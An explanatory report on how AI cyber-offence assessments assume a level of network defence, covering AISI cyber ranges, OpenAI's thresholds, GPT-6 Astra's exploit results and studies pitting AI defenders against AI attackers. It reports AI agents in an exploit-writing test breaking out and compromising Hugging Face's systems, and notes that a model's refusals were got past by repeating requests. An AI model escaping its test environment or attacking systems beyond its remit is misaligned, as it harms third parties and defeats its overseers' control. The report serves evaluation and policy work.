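# Choosing the defensive maturity level assumed in AI cyber assessments

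## What does it mean to assume a level of defence?

AI developers and government institutes test how well advanced AI models can break into computer networks. The results of these cyber assessments inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Defensive maturity is the usual term for how fully and reliably an organisation prevents, detects and responds to intrusions. Assessors who choose a target network also choose a level of defensive maturity, even if they don't record it or the network has no defences. That choice limits what they can learn from the result about harm outside the laboratory.

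Two firms with identical networks and security software can differ in whether they have an active defender, meaning a person or automated system that investigates and responds to an intrusion while it is under way. For example, both firms might run endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which records activity on laptops and servers, flags suspicious behaviour and can block some of it. On a Saturday night, the same AI attacker logs in to each firm with an employee's stolen password and starts looking for an administrator's account. The software raises the same alert at both firms. At the first, the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody checks, so the attacker has until at least Monday. At the second, an analyst on the night shift reads it, cuts the laptop off from the network and resets the password, ending the attack within an hour.

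Assessors mostly study such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a break-in does no harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one called "The Last Ones". An attacker there has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. A company with staff on duty overnight might well notice an attack that long. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the range had no defenders or defensive tools, and that the attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alert.

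Many tests also give the attacker initial access, which is a first foothold in the network, such as a working account on one laptop. This saves time and lets the assessor concentrate on the later steps, but it also bypasses much of the protection that preventive controls provide. Preventive controls make entry or spread harder. They include prompt patching, restricted administrator rights and multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

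### Getting in and staying in

A network's level of defence involves at least two quantities: how hard the network is to enter, and how quickly someone notices and removes an intruder. People often combine the two when they call a network well or badly defended, but a firm can be good at one and poor at the other. The distinction matters when interpreting test results.

Suppose an AI attacker tries 100 firms like the first one above and gets into 30. Nobody is looking, so all 30 attacks run to completion. Against 100 firms like the second it also gets into 30, but the night shifts catch 24 of these and only 6 finish. Now add firms of another sort, with unread alerts but excellent patching and login security, where the attacker gets into 6 out of 100 and finishes all 6. The well-patched firms and the firms with night shifts suffer equally often. Put both on a range that grants initial access,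 though, and the attacker completes 100 attempts out of 100 against good patching and 20 out of 100 against the night shift. The chance of a completed attack is

P(entry) × P(finishing before removal, given entry),

and an assessor who hands over a foothold has set the first factor to one.

The two factors interact. Restricted administrator rights also slow an intruder down after entry, so the well-patched firms would probably do somewhat better on the range than 100 losses in 100. But delay hurts an attacker most when a team is monitoring the network, because the attacker has more time in which to trip an alarm. If nobody is monitoring, ten extra hours of work are a nuisance, and for an AI system mostly a larger computing bill.

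Real firms seem to adopt preventive measures first. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection, while 30% did any user monitoring. Monitoring users is not quite the same as reading security alerts, so the gap is only rough evidence.

The word "hardened" can describe very different levels of defence. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), by the Australian Signals Directorate, uses hardening for technical measures that make a break-in less likely, and it assesses readiness for incidents separately. AISI plans future ranges that simulate "hardened and defended environments", some of them with active monitoring and real-time incident response. So a report that a model beat a "hardened target" could mean that it got past good patching with nobody monitoring the system,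 or that it beat a team responding in real time.

One way to see the effect of active defence is to keep the network fixed and vary the defenders, so that a change in the attacker's success can be attributed to them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) ran AI attackers on the same infrastructure with and without AI defenders, and tried several ways of deploying the defenders, from guarding a chokepoint to guarding individual machines.

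### Three working tiers

A cyber range can easily leave out the person who monitors alerts, so the first thing to establish about a real organisation is who, if anyone, looks at its alerts. Three defender tiers follow from the answer. They are a working scale for interpreting test results, and no standards body has issued them.

- **Unmonitored:** nobody regularly reviews logs or security alerts, whatever preventive controls exist. The firm with the forgotten mailbox belongs here in spite of its EDR.
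- **Monitored:** detection tools run and people do look at the alerts, but not around the clock. An intruder who arrives on Friday evening may have the weekend.
- **Staffed:** an in-house or hired team watches alerts day and night and can contain an intruder.

The tiers don't cover how hard the network is to enter, so a full description of a target needs to include that too, such as "unmonitored, with patches applied promptly and multi-factor login".

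The line between unmonitored and staffed firms is blurry. EDR that blocks attacks automatically gives an unmonitored firm a little of the protection of a night shift, and software is taking over more of the analyst's work. The June 2026 edition of the security manual from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) includes a control for using suitable AI models to help detect security events. If an automated system could investigate and contain an overnight intrusion as reliably as people do, it would make sense to count the firm using it as staffed. A tool that only sorts alerts for someone to read the next morning would not be enough.

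### Why size is a poor substitute

An organisation's headcount does not determine its tier, although headcount is easy to look up. A twelve-person accountancy practice is in the staffed tier if it pays for a monitoring service whose analysts watch its alerts through the night and can isolate a laptop remotely. A manufacturer with 4,000 employees and three security specialists who all go home at six is in the monitored tier and, other things being equal, is the easier target at 2 a.m.

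Whether the practice belongs in the staffed tier depends on the terms of the contract. If the service is only allowed to telephone the owner, and the owner is asleep, the practice has bought detection without response and does not belong in that tier. For the same reason, a count of firms with outside help is hard to interpret. DSIT and Home Office found that 44% of UK micro businesses, the smallest size class, had an external cyber security provider, but that figure may include both providers that watch alerts all night and providers that set up a firewall and come back once a year.

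A target's size still gives some indication of its defences. Large firms in the same survey were much more likely than micro businesses to have a formal incident response plan, so headcount is better than a blind guess when an assessor knows nothing else about the target. But it cannot replace facts about the target's monitoring when those are available.

### What the official scales measure

An assessor might prefer to use an established scale. Governments have published several to help organisations improve their own security, and four of the best known measure different things.

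Britain's scheme is the most purely preventive. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets the requirements for a basic security certificate, which cover firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. A certified firm must install fixes for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days and use multi-factor authentication for cloud services. It does not have to review logs or prepare a response to an intrusion, and backups are only recommended.

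Australia's scale begins with prevention and adds detection at higher levels. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, last updated in November 2023) has levels from 0 to 3 for eight strategies, including patching, application control and backups. The agency calls the eight a minimum set of preventative measures. Level 1 requires no log analysis. Level 2 requires timely analysis of logs from internet-facing servers, and an incident response plan that the organisation enacts once it identifies an incident. Level 3 extends the log analysis to other servers and to workstations.

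Unlike other maturity scales, the Essential Eight matches its levels to kinds of attacker. Level 1 is for opportunists who use widely available tools on any victim they can find. Level 2 assumes attackers who invest a bit more time in a target and in their tools, and Level 3 assumes adaptive attackers who will work around a particular victim's controls. This pairing of defences with attackers makes the scale attractive for AI assessments, but it depends on attackers' effort being scarce. If a model could tailor its attack to each of a thousand small firms with little effort, the opportunists of Level 1 would start to behave like the adaptive attackers of Level 3, and a firm that had sensibly aimed for Level 1 would face attackers it had not planned for.

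The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* is much broader, with more than 350 practices in ten domains. The energy industry developed it, but any organisation can use it, and a published risk model has used its levels to describe targets. Version 2.1 (US Department of Energy, 2022) defines maturity indicator levels from 0 to 3 and applies them to each domain independently, so a company can be at level 1 in some domains and level 3 in others, and its prevention and detection are rated separately. For identity and access, level 2 calls for stronger or multi-factor login for higher-risk access, and level 3 calls for multi-factor login wherever feasible. For Situational Awareness, level 1 means periodic reviews of logs and alerts, which may be ad hoc. Level 2 adds configured alarms, and level 3 adds a near-real-time understanding of the organisation's security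 state.

But C2M2 also sets management requirements in every domain. An organisation needs documented procedures and adequate resources from level 2 upwards, and at level 3 it also needs policies, assigned responsibilities and a way to track whether the work is effective. The accountancy practice with the hired night watch might have no written procedures. It would then stay at level 1 for Situational Awareness, below a company that has thorough documentation but no one on duty after six.

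The tiers in the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST (2024), the US standards agency, are almost entirely about how rigorously an organisation governs and manages cyber risk. They run from Partial (Tier 1) through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Adaptive (Tier 4). At Tier 4, for example, executives monitor cyber risk in the same context as financial risk. The framework distinguishes prevention from detection in its six Functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which are headings for security outcomes and have no levels of their own. An organisation can assign a tier to a single Function, and an assessor would learn more from "Tier 3 for Detect" than from "Tier 3" alone. The assessor would then know how the organisation runs its detection work, but still not how fast anyone catches an intruder.

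### Why no exact conversion exists

Even the two most preventive scales differ enough that an organisation can pass either and fail the other. Essential Eight Level 1 gives an organisation 48 hours to fix a critical flaw in an online service, while Cyber Essentials allows 14 days. Cyber Essentials is stricter about the operating systems of ordinary workstations, where it still requires serious flaws to be fixed within 14 days and Level 1 allows a month. Of the two, only Cyber Essentials requires firewalls, and only the Essential Eight requires backups.

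The rules for combining ratings into an overall level also differ. An organisation's overall Essential Eight level is the level of its weakest strategy, so an organisation with seven strategies at Level 3 and backups at Level 1 is rated Level 1. But backups hardly matter against an attacker who only wants to steal data. The Australian Signals Directorate also accepts compensating controls, which are substitutes that give equivalent protection, so two organisations at the same level may have different defences.

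The scales also change over time. When the Australian agency tightened its model in November 2023, some government bodies stopped qualifying for Level 2 although their networks had not become any weaker. Cyber Essentials changes every year, according to IASME's *Important Update* (2026), a notice from the scheme's operator, though its five controls stayed the same in April 2026. NIST's tiers are even less fixed, because a quick-start guide from NIST (2024) lets organisations reuse the published tier descriptions, customise them or write their own. Two firms at "Tier 3" may therefore mean different things by it. The US Department of Energy has mapped C2M2's practices to the previous version of the NIST framework, and a mapping to the current version is still to come. This mapping matches practices to outcomes, so it does not convert a C2M2 level into a NIST tier.

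What an assessor can do is ask how much monitoring each rating guarantees, and which defender tiers that leaves open.

| Rating | Review of logs or alerts it requires | Defender tiers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials certificate | None | Any |
| Essential Eight Level 1 | None | Any |
| Essential Eight Level 2 | Timely analysis for internet-facing servers | Monitored or staffed |
| Essential Eight Level 3 | Timely analysis for all servers and workstations | Monitored or staffed |
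| C2M2 level 1 in Situational Awareness | Periodic, possibly ad hoc | Any, if the reviews are too irregular to count |
| C2M2 level 3 in Situational Awareness | Near-real-time picture of security | Monitored or staffed |
| NIST Tiers 1 to 4 | Depends on the description the organisation uses | Unknown without further detail |

No rating in the table requires a team on duty overnight. C2M2's level 3 comes closest, but its up-to-the-minute picture is of little use if nobody is monitoring it at night. To place a rated organisation in the staffed tier, an assessor has to find out separately who watches the alerts at night and what they may shut down without asking for approval.

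## Which defences do current AI tests and safety thresholds assume?

The public tests that come closest to a complete network attack have mostly assumed a victim in the unmonitored tier. AI companies' published safety thresholds, the capability levels at which they promise extra safeguards, tend to refer to "hardened" targets. OpenAI applied such thresholds to several models in 2026 without defining "hardened". A model's test result and safety rating can therefore assume victims with very different defences.

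### Two networks with nobody watching

AISI has done much of this testing on two ranges. "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate range, has four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines, according to AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical equipment. Experts built both networks with a chain of vulnerabilities, so a route to the end always exists. The attacker starts with initial access.

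Both ranges lack defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. They represent a company near the bottom of the unmonitored tier, since even the firm with the forgotten mailbox had EDR.

AISI often reports results as the average number of steps completed, which can make an attacker look closer to success than it is. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, though it now puts the total at 20 hours. By the original estimate, the run completed 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work.

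The lack of any penalty for alerts probably affects the results too. AISI limits how many tokens (fragments of text) a model can read and write in each run, and found that models got further as the limit rose. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A higher limit lets a model make more attempts, but a security team on duty would have a chance to notice each one. Raising the limit would therefore probably help less against an organisation with such a team, though how much less can't be measured on a range without defenders.

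### Results from 2024 to July 2026

With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps on the corporate range and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish the range, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

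Those three complete runs were new, and they account for most of the improvement. They contributed 96 of roughly 220 steps. Mythos Preview's other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6 usually completed.

Models took a little longer to complete the industrial range. Up to February, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview did not finish it in April either. AISI warned against reading much into that failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the attempt was not a good measure of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

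A month later, AISI had results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds 3 times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from 3 completions to 6 on the corporate range may therefore be partly luck, although the Cooling Tower completions also suggest improvement.

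The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July the leading models, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could nearly complete the full corporate range. AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models.

The July post mainly covered open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far on the corporate range as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full run cost an estimated $46, compared with roughly $85 for either Claude model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse but cost only $1.19. Safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of AISI's smaller, single-skill tasks, but AISI overcame this by repeating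 the request a few times.

These prices matter most for the unmonitored tier. A developer can monitor a closed model for misuse and ban attackers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. If an open-weight model becomes able to complete an attack on an undefended network for $46, an attacker can afford to try many small firms. GLM-5.2 did not yet have this capability in July.

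### How AISI arrived at "small, weakly defended"

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. Each part of that description matches a feature of the test range. The range is small, with about 20 machines, weakly defended, because no person or software responds to alerts, and vulnerable, because its builders put weaknesses in it. AISI included the condition about access because it gives the attacker a foothold in the network.

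The words "at least" also matter, because AISI had no grounds for setting an upper limit. It had not seen the model fail against a defender, and it wrote that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. People who cite the result as proof that AI can take over a company leave out the qualifications. It would be just as wrong to cite it as evidence that a security team would have stopped the model, because the test didn't include one.

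In May, AISI used the phrase "small, undefended enterprise networks", which is more exact than "weakly defended" because nobody was defending the range. "Weakly defended" could suggest a firm where somebody reads the logs on weekdays. The result might still apply to some firms in the monitored tier if they are attacked at a weekend, when no staff are watching, although the attacker would still have to deal with the firm's detection software.

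Leaving defenders out of a test is fairly realistic for an unmonitored firm. But the ranges also grant initial access and guarantee a route from that foothold to full control. A small unmonitored firm that patches promptly and restricts administrator rights may have no such route, or only one that requires finding a new vulnerability. The results therefore probably overstate the danger to well-patched unmonitored firms and are most relevant to neglected ones.

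### A network with no planted route

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces a range called "Zero Energy" that no longer guarantees the attacker a route. The range's designers threat-modelled the network (worked through how someone might attack it) and had the security of the design reviewed. They planted no path to compromise, so the attacker had to discover one. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

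GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly took over the network in The Last Ones, which has weaknesses built into it, but could not finish a single attack on a network that had been through a security review. The two ranges surely differ in other ways, so the review can't explain the whole gap. Still, this is a good reason not to extend results from the older ranges to firms with strong preventive controls. Such a gap may not last long, since OpenAI's next flagship model closed this one.

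EconoTimes describes Zero Energy as a hardened corporate network. A design review makes a network harder to enter and move through, but it doesn't provide staff to monitor the network. AISI's summary of the test mentions no defenders, so the results are best taken as evidence about prevention. Other testers, including the consulting firm Booz Allen, have put working defences into their networks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* discusses Booz Allen's test.

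### The defender in OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and commits to halting development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. Whether work on a model continues may therefore depend on a judgement about which targets the model can break into.

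A model reaches the High threshold if it either automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against "hardened targets" given only a general goal, or if it can produce working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

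OpenAI attaches no minimum standard of patching, monitoring or response time to any of these phrases. A small firm with a Cyber Essentials certificate and nobody reading its security alerts could count as "reasonably hardened", as could a bank with analysts on duty all night. The exploit condition for High doesn't specify a defender, so an operationally relevant flaw could be in software used by a corner shop, a ministry or both.

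The High threshold also doesn't match the danger OpenAI gives as the reason for it, which is that AI will scale up the volume of existing cyberattacks. Attackers who want volume don't need to break into well-defended targets. A model that could automate break-ins at thousands of neglected firms, but not at better-defended ones, would fail the attack condition while doing much of what OpenAI is worried about. In practice, such a model might still reach High through the exploit condition, but its classification would then depend on wording that doesn't specify any level of defence.

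OpenAI repeated the wording in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators in California and the European Union. The document has three tiers for cyber offence, which are unrelated to the defender tiers. Tier 1 covers material help with known attack methods and does not specify a target. Tiers 2 and 3 reuse the High and Critical conditions. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

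The examples in the document for regulators come a little closer to describing a defender. For Tier 2, OpenAI lists long-running stealthy campaigns and the ability to avoid discovery. This suggests a target with some monitoring, because an attacker only needs stealth if someone might detect the attack. Tier 3 includes adapting to "hardened security defenses". But OpenAI doesn't require testers to include these examples, so they don't establish what defences the target is assumed to have.

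OpenAI's definitions of harm suggest that it is mainly concerned with attacks on large organisations. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document for regulators sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident. No small business can lose a billion dollars. A thousand separate break-ins at small businesses might cost that much together, but it is unclear whether they would count as one incident.

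### A dispute that turned on the wording

The lack of a definition became a practical problem in July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, when they broke out and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that outside experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own Critical threshold. Fortune explained that threshold in terms of a "well-defended target".

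OpenAI implicitly disagreed when it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. People could disagree about how novel the attack was and how general its goal was. The answer also depends on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, which nobody can determine from the framework. A technology company that hosts other people's software presumably has better defences than an accountancy practice, but OpenAI hasn't specified how strong defences must be for a target to count as hardened.

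In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop its Preparedness Framework further and said the new approach should better reflect what future models can do and the environments in which they operate. Two weeks later, it applied the Critical conditions from April 2025 to its next model.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

That model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra that month with stronger safeguards and set out the evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

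The most striking evidence came from two laboratory attacks on widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. It had source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a web browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The adapted attack broke out of the browser's sandbox, the compartment meant to contain such attacks, and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took 12 hours to find a way from an ordinary user account to full control.

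OpenAI also used automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that some of those flaws were in its training data. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time on a newer set, which OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, compared with 5.5% for the smaller GPT-6 Sol.

In these tests, "hardened" refers to protections inside a piece of software. The browser test included no surrounding company, no logs, and no analyst who could disconnect the machine. The browser attack begins when the browser opens a file, and the operating-system attack begins from an account on the computer, so both assume that the attacker already has a way to reach the victim.

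The findings still matter a great deal for real organisations, but differently in each tier. A zero-day flaw has no fix to install, so even a perfectly patched firm is exposed, at least until the maker finds out. The firm must rely on its other preventive controls and on noticing the intruder afterwards, which an unmonitored firm has little chance of doing. If models like Astra make zero-day exploits easy to produce, the difference between an unmonitored firm and a staffed one becomes more important, and OpenAI's laboratory tests did not cover that difference.

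### What outside testers found

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on FrontierCyber, a suite that sets objectives on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware without planting any flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-day flaws in databases, browsers and mobile phones. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, "Elite", which has seven by OpenAI's count. Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

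This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra beat a hardened browser and operating system, because the two companies measured different things. Irregular's browser test had the sandbox off, so Astra's exploit would have needed a further step to compromise an ordinary installation. OpenAI's experts saw Astra take that step on the public release. OpenAI therefore has the stronger browser result, and its long run with many cooperating agents may explain part of the difference. Irregular doesn't say what would make a target fully hardened. Its difficulty ratings can't replace that definition, because they are predictions and sometimes poor ones. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges and 14% of the Easy ones.

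Irregular also ran a smaller suite of 22 narrow tasks. Astra's average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in evasion it was 52%, practically unchanged from Sol's 51%. Evasion is probably the skill an attacker needs most against an organisation that monitors its alerts. With so few tasks the numbers are rough, but Astra seems to have improved much more at breaking software than at staying hidden.

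OpenAI rated Astra Critical although nobody had shown it beating a well-defended organisation. Either condition is enough for that rating, and OpenAI's account of its decision closely follows the exploit condition. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". Whether a browser, an operating system and Irregular's list of products count as "many" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's approach also leaves room for caution. In its document for regulators, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out.

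The rating seems reasonable on those terms, but it is not a finding about organisations with security staff. OpenAI's summary phrase, "well-protected systems", makes it easy to misread as one. Zero Energy was closer to the attack condition because Astra had to find its own way through a whole network, but AISI published those results three months after OpenAI made its decision.

### Models rated High on weaker evidence

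OpenAI has kept using both the High and Critical levels. In late September it rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the smaller models in the family, as High. The successors to Astra and Sol came out in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity, which put Sol's successor at a higher level than Sol.

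The evidence for the High ratings has matched the wording of the threshold less closely than Astra's did. Until Astra, OpenAI assessed High capability with tests that included an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model looks for hidden text in a system with a deliberate weakness. CVE-Bench uses publicly catalogued flaws. Neither resembles an operation against a reasonably hardened company, where an attacker has to move through a network that people are trying to protect. OpenAI has retired both tests because its models became too good at them. For Sol and Luna, it relied on its newer automated tests, most of which concern flaws in individual programs.

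This may not have led to wrong ratings. A model can meet the exploit condition through its skill at finding and exploiting flaws, with no victim organisation involved. Results on AISI's ranges also give some independent support for the boundary between High and Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol (High) nearly completed the vulnerable network and failed on the reviewed one, while both Astra models (Critical) succeeded on the reviewed network. But a High rating does not mean that anyone has tested the model against a reasonably hardened target.

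OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios is also biased towards large victims. Its safeguards for Astra plan for a self-spreading exploit in a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. The self-spreading exploit would reach small unmonitored firms as well as large ones. The other two scenarios are attacks on organisations that would probably have staff watching for intrusions, which makes it a bigger problem that most of the tests include no such staff.

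### Tests and thresholds side by side

Meta's 2025 framework described its target more concretely, as a corporate network protected to best practice. Two testers working from that description would probably build roughly similar networks. But best practice might mean only prompt patching and multi-factor login, or it might also include a team that responds at night. AISI's older ranges would be too weak on either reading.

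The table sorts the tests and thresholds by the defender they involve. A phrase with several possible readings appears under the most natural ones.

| Defender | Tests | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored organisation | The Last Ones; Cooling Tower | High attack condition, if good patching alone makes a target "reasonably hardened" |
| Monitored organisation | None of those described above in detail | High attack condition, on a stricter reading |
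| Staffed organisation | None of those described above in detail | Critical attack condition; Meta's 2025 wording, if best practice includes a night team |
| Organisation whose monitoring is unspecified | Zero Energy | Meta's 2025 wording, if it covers only preventive controls |
| Software or devices, with no organisation around them | OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests; ExploitBench; FrontierCyber | Critical exploit condition |
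| No defender named | Capture-the-flag challenges | High exploit condition; Tier 1 for regulators |

The Critical exploit condition is the only one whose wording and evidence concern the same kind of target, hardened software. For the attack conditions, the developer would first have to describe the target. "Hardened" could become, for example, "fully patched, with multi-factor login, EDR on every machine and a team that can isolate a computer within 30 minutes at any hour". Another company might prefer a different standard, but an outside tester could build a network to this specification and test whether the model gets through it.

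## How much does a stronger defence change an AI attacker's results?

Working defences stopped an AI attacker completely in some tests and made no visible difference in others. The results depended a lot on how much of the network the defender controlled and on the state of the network before the attack. Few public tests include working defences, and most of those have too few runs to give a reliable figure. In tests with an active defender, the defender was another AI system, so none measured how well a human security team would do.

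### One network, with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an April 2026 study led by the security company Alias Robotics, provides the most direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a network of 6 machines and another of 30, with 60 minutes per attempt to collect flags, which are markers that prove an attacker reached a machine. The researchers then repeated the attacks with AI defenders that could read logs, change settings and block the attacker.

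Without a defender, Opus 4.6 captured all 6 flags on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one. A defender limited to one machine helped a little on the small network, where the attacker still captured 4 flags, and hardly at all on the large one, where it captured between 18 and 21. The attacker got around the guarded machine by exploiting others with the same weakness. When the defence covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network. One central defender worked as well as a separate defender on each machine, and cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session in model fees.

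These zeros are less impressive than they look. The defenders won mainly by locking machines down in the first few minutes, and on the large network they blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The score counts only captured flags, so a defender loses no points for cutting off the company's own staff and customers. A firm with an online shop could not keep that defence in place for long. It resembles a very strict preventive control applied at the last minute more than a team catching an intruder. The study also gives only one result for each set-up, so it does not show how often the same defender would fail.

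### Twenty runs on two larger ranges

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) included an active AI defender in all 20 runs. It mainly tested whether AI attackers can imitate known state-linked hacking groups, so Opus 4.6 attacked under five personas. Each persona faced two defenders on two ranges. The defenders were Opus 4.6 itself and alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics.

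The enterprise range represents a technology company with about 20 machines. The military range represents a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls, with about 15 machines between them. Both ranges have open-source tools that collect security alerts and let a defender inspect and control the machines. The defender could block network addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. The defender had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

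All 10 enterprise runs ended in compromise, and all 10 military runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The April study had used the same two ranges and run some sessions without a defender, so the results can be compared. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled at the end of each session.

| Defender | Enterprise range | Military range |
|---|---|---|
| None (April) | 6, 11 | 3, 8, 3, 16 |
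| alias2-mini (April) | 11 | 0 |
| alias2-mini (June) | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| Opus 4.6 (April) | 6 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 (June) | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

On the enterprise range, alias2-mini did no better than having no defender. Opus 4.6 roughly halved the losses compared with alias2-mini, and did better against all five personas. It is less certain that Opus 4.6 also did better than no defender, because there were only two undefended sessions, and in the one that ended with 6 machines taken, some workstations had crashed before the attacker could take them. In April, Opus 4.6 also slowed the attack to about 12 hours, compared with 4 in the better undefended session, but the attacker still gained control of the company's central account system.

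The April study's summary says that defence cut attacker success to between 0% and 55% of its original level. The 55% comes from the enterprise range, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The summary leaves out weaker results, including alias2-mini's failure on the same range and the results for defenders confined to one machine. Balassone and colleagues misquote the finding as a reduction *by* 0–55%, which would mean the attacker always kept at least 45% of its success.

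The clean split in June also depends partly on how the researchers labelled the runs. They defined a compromise as control of the central account system or of at least three machines. Yet they labelled one enterprise run a compromise even though the defender kept the attacker out of everything except two firewalls. In a military run, the attacker also took two machines, but they labelled it a defence because the break-in came after the defender's session had ended. These two cases don't change the overall pattern, but "10 out of 10" overstates how clean the split was.

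### Why the gap between the ranges does not measure defence

In the June study, the company network lost every time and the military network always held out, but stronger defence does not explain the difference, because both had the same monitoring tools and the same two AI defenders. The military network was much harder to attack even when undefended. Opus 4.6 needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take it over completely without opposition, and one undefended ten-hour session ended with only 3 machines. A six-hour attack would probably have fallen well short of a full takeover even with no defenders.

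Balassone and colleagues credit the military network's layout, which makes it hard for an intruder to move between its parts. That is plausible, but the ranges also differed in other ways. The enterprise range had preset passwords on its network equipment and security tools, while the military range had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. In April, alias2-mini defended the military range by putting firewall rules on its own machine and watching the wrong part of the network, but the attacker still made no progress. The researchers attribute this mainly to protections already in place. Nobody has run the military layout with the enterprise passwords, or the reverse, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

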